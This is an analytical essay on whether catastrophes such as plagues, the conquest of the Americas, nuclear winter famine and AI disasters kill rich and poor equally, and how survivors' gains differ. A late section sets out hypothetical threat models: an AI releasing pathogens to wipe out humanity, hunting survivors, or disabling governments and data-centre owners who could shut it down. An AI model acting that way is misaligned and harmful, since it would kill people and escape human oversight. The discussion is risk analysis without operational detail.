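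They did face extra risk, but each kind of mark raised the risk of death less in London than in Denmark, according to a summary from the University at Albany. The plague was therefore more likely to kill people in poor health, but health made less difference than it did for ordinary causes of death. We would expect this from Scanlan's work, since death was far more common during the plague.

Other evidence conflicts with the London result. *To Be Frail or Not to Be Frail*, a review of frailty research, describes a study of victims from a plague hospital at Imola, Italy. The study found that the plague also killed people with few signs of frailty. Italian cities set up such hospitals only after the Black Death, so these victims probably died in a later outbreak. The frail may also have been at higher risk even though some healthy people died.

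Alfani thinks that frailty during the Black Death depended much more on age than on status, and *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* concludes that the effect of social position is still unclear. English records suggest that rank gave some protection. The historian J. C. Russell estimated from inheritance inquiries that about 27% of the great landholders died, while church registers suggest that more than 40% of parish priests did. But priests visited the dying, so their death rate may have been unusually high.

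From the fifteenth century, plague increasingly killed the poor. Alfani describes research which found that London's outbreaks between 1560 and 1665 usually began in the poorest parishes, and that people in the richest parishes were less likely to die. Italian authorities, who blamed the poor for spreading the disease, made this inequality worse by expelling beggars and confining other poor people outside the city walls, where many caught it.

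Historians disagree about whether the last great Italian plagues again killed rich and poor alike. *The sex‐selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues* cites work arguing that they did. Alfani agrees that they killed many of the elite, but believes the poor still had a higher risk. In 1630 almost 20% of the members of Venice's Great Council died, compared with about 40% of the Venetian Republic's population. The comparison is rough because the Republic included mainland cities such as Verona, which lost more than 60% of its people. In Genoa, the plague of 1656–57 killed 40% of the members of the two governing councils.

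The size of a plague's death toll did not determine how equally rich and poor died. In the worst-hit parts of Italy, the seventeenth-century plagues killed about as large a share of people as the Black Death had, but the difference between rich and poor death rates was probably clearer. By then the rich knew what plague was, and the authorities had rules for dealing with it.

### The Americas after 1492

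The collapse of Indigenous populations in the Americas was far more unequal. After Europeans arrived in 1492, epidemics of smallpox, measles and typhus killed people who had never encountered these diseases, and conquest, forced labour and hunger added to the deaths. Alfani writes that the population of densely settled areas such as Mexico may have fallen by more than 80%, though historians dispute the figures. On Hispaniola, where Columbus founded his first colony, the Taíno numbered at least 100,000 in 1492. By the mid-1500s, Spanish observers counted a few hundred.

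High rank offered little protection from smallpox, which killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520. But most Spaniards were immune because they had survived the disease as children. People in Europe did not suffer from the American epidemics, and many gained from the land and silver that the conquerors took.

A disaster can therefore almost wipe out one people without coming close to wiping out humanity. Suppose the Americas held a tenth of the world's population and 90% of the people there died. Those deaths would amount to 9% of the world's population, slightly below the 10% that Sundaram and Mani use as one benchmark for a global catastrophe. When a population is a small share of humanity, it can be nearly wiped out even if the death rate elsewhere is zero, so its near-extinction doesn't limit how unequal death rates can be.

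### Equality among the survivors

Some people cite the Black Death as evidence that catastrophes make societies more equal. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass violence and disasters on this scale have greatly reduced economic inequality. His claim is about how much the survivors own and earn, so it can be true whether or not rich and poor died at the same rate.

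Alfani explains the main mechanism with a simple model of a farming economy, in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, land *R* and labour *L*:

Y = A × R^α × L^β, with α + β = 1

If landowners and workers each earn what an extra unit of land or labour would produce, the ratio of rent *r* to wages *w* is:

r ÷ w = (α ÷ β) × (L ÷ R)

Plague reduces *L* but leaves *R* unchanged. If half the workers die, rent falls by half relative to wages. A field that had cost a labourer 40 days' pay to rent would then cost 20.

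Records from several places fit this model. In the Tuscan city of Prato, the Gini index of wealth inequality fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. The index is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one household owns almost everything. In England, the share of households too poor to afford a basic but respectable standard of living fell from about 41% in 1290 to 22% in 1381.

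But Alfani shows that mass death did not always have this effect. The plague of 1630 killed 46% of Milan's people, and real wages there did not rise. The loss of skilled workers and business owners had probably reduced demand for labour as well as supply. By then rich families had also adopted legal arrangements that kept an estate whole when its owner died. In sixteenth-century Mexico, Spanish rulers forced people to work, so wages stayed flat even as workers became scarce.

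Inequality can also fall because the poor have died. Imagine a village of ten households, where five own farms of equal size and five own nothing. If disease kills everyone in the five poor households and no one else, wealth becomes perfectly equal among the surviving households. Alfani suspects that something similar happened in the Venetian Republic, where the share of households without property fell from 3.9% to 2.3% between 1600 and 1650. Few of the poor had probably become richer, since neither wages nor the distribution of wealth had moved in their favour.

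Survivors of an AI disaster would have less reason to expect the gains that English labourers made after 1348. Those labourers could demand more because landowners needed them. If machines could do most of the work, a shortage of people would not raise wages much.

### Nuclear war and the famine after it

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without controlling a weapon. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that a race between great powers to develop AI could discourage cooperation and make armed conflict more likely. If the conflict became nuclear, the deaths would follow the same pattern as in any other nuclear war.

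The explosions in a nuclear war would kill people in the countries under attack, many of which would be rich if the war were between the United States and Russia. Most of the later deaths could come from hunger, because burning cities might send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years, which scientists call nuclear winter.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) simulated five wars between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. They estimated the soot from each war, put it into a climate model, and calculated the effect on maize, rice, wheat and soybeans in each country, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*. They also examined livestock pasture and fisheries. The table combines these results with the death tolls in CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*.

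| | Smallest India–Pakistan war | US–Russia war |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths | 27 million | 360 million |
| Deaths from hunger | 255 million | more than 5 billion |
| Fall in world calorie production | 7% | about 90% |

The direct death tolls are in line with earlier estimates, which *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) summarises as tens to hundreds of millions. In both wars, hunger would kill roughly ten times as many people as the weapons, or more.

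The smallest war would cut food production by 7%, which would leave enough for everyone if people shared it. That would be the largest worldwide drop since records began in 1961, but about half the fall in food production per person that China had in 1959. As in earlier famines, deaths would depend on who could still get food. Researchers at Rutgers warn that exporters such as Russia and the United States might keep their harvests for themselves, leaving countries in Africa and the Middle East without the grain they import. The poor in those countries would probably starve first.

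Deaths from the US–Russia war would follow a different pattern, because the cold would do the most damage to farming far from the equator. The physicist Max Tegmark, summarising the study, put the share of people who would starve to death at around 99% in the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Australia was an exception, because its wheat could still feed its people. Xia and colleagues also expected New Zealand to fare better than most countries, but warned that refugees would probably try to reach both countries.

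Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* (2022) notes that the study used the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. About 2.4 billion of those people lived in the places on Tegmark's list. If 99% of them starved, and a little over 5 billion people starved worldwide, then between 60% and 70% of everyone else would starve. The death rate in the listed places would be only about 1.5 times the rate elsewhere, but people elsewhere would be more than 30 times as likely to survive. Most people in the world's richest countries would be in the group less likely to survive.

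That result depends on the assumption that international trade stops. If trade continued, rich countries that still had money and working ports could outbid poor ones for food from the southern hemisphere. The famine might then kill more people in countries that could have fed themselves. So whether wealth would protect anyone depends partly on whether governments ban exports, as several rice-growing countries did when prices rose in 2007–08.

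Jehn (2026) points out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that Xia and colleagues also assume people would adapt very little. He cites research suggesting that continued trade, food aid, and new sources such as seaweed could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. This is physically possible, but governments would have to cooperate soon after a nuclear war. Jehn adds that without trade and aid, people in low-income countries might not get enough of the new foods. He worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops and promotes such foods, so he may be more optimistic about them than other researchers.

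Scientists also disagree about whether nuclear winter would happen. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted much less soot in the upper atmosphere than forecasts of nuclear winter do. Outsiders cannot easily check their work because the code and data are hard to obtain. But most forecasts of nuclear winter come from a small group and rely on the same climate simulations. The main unknown is how much of a modern city would burn. If little soot rose that high, most of the deaths would be in the countries that the bombs hit.

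Even the worst forecast for a nuclear war leaves more than a billion people alive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, considers it unlikely that such a war would directly kill everyone. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity, but people's chances of dying could still be far from equal.

### AI systems beyond human control

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists three ways that advanced AI could do permanent damage. It could kill everyone, take control from humanity for good, or help create a totalitarian government that nobody can remove. Only extinction would guarantee the same death rate for every group.

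A quick extinction would affect rich and poor equally because the rich would have no time to use their wealth. An AI system far more capable than any person might cause one by, for example, releasing several deadly pathogens in many cities at once. Rich people can usually protect themselves by buying distance, medical care or supplies. A billionaire with a shelter and two years of food might live two years longer than the neighbours, but would still die if it never became safe to come out.

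If the attack fell slightly short, the survivors might not be the rich. A pathogen could miss remote islands with few visitors, many of which are poor, as influenza missed American Samoa in 1918 because of the territory's quarantine. But unlike a virus, an AI system trying to leave nobody alive could look for the survivors.

A slower takeover could be very unequal. At first, an AI system might need people to run power stations, repair machines and make computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep them fed. Many of these workers live in rich countries or East Asia. People whose work the system did not need could lose their income and then their entitlement to food, without anyone setting out to kill them.

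The system might instead begin by disabling whoever was most able to shut it down, such as the American and Chinese governments and the companies that own the largest data centres. A farming village with no data centre nearby might then be safe for years. Past catastrophes are little help in judging which of these accounts is more likely.

Even if everyone eventually died, the order of the deaths would matter. Suppose an AI system's actions kill everyone in one country in the first year and everyone in another 20 years later. Over the whole period, the ratio of the two countries' death rates is 1, but people in the second country had up to 20 more years of life. Researchers compare deaths within a fixed time because every generation's death rate reaches 100% over a long enough period.

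Permanent loss of control might not kill many people. Humanity could survive with no say in its future, and an AI system might treat some people much better than others. Under a totalitarian government, the rulers and their allies could live well while everyone else depended on their goodwill. If AI did the work and policed the population, the rulers would have little reason to fear a strike or a revolt. The inequality could then last much longer than any left by a past plague or famine.

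### Equal deaths and unequal gains

People who face the same risk of death from AI may benefit very differently from the work that creates it. Suppose a company's work carries a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years. One of its shareholders might make a million dollars in that time, while a farmer with no electricity receives nothing.

The poor might have more to gain in some cases. A working AI clinic could save a child in a village that has never had a doctor, which is worth more to the family than another million dollars is to a shareholder. Some people in that village might willingly accept a 1% risk of disaster in exchange for the clinic, but nobody has offered them that choice.

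Benefits also tend to reach countries at different times. If rich countries got useful AI medicine in the second year, poor countries were due to get it in the ninth, and the disaster came in the seventh, people in rich countries would have had five years of better health care, while people in poor countries would have died before it reached them.
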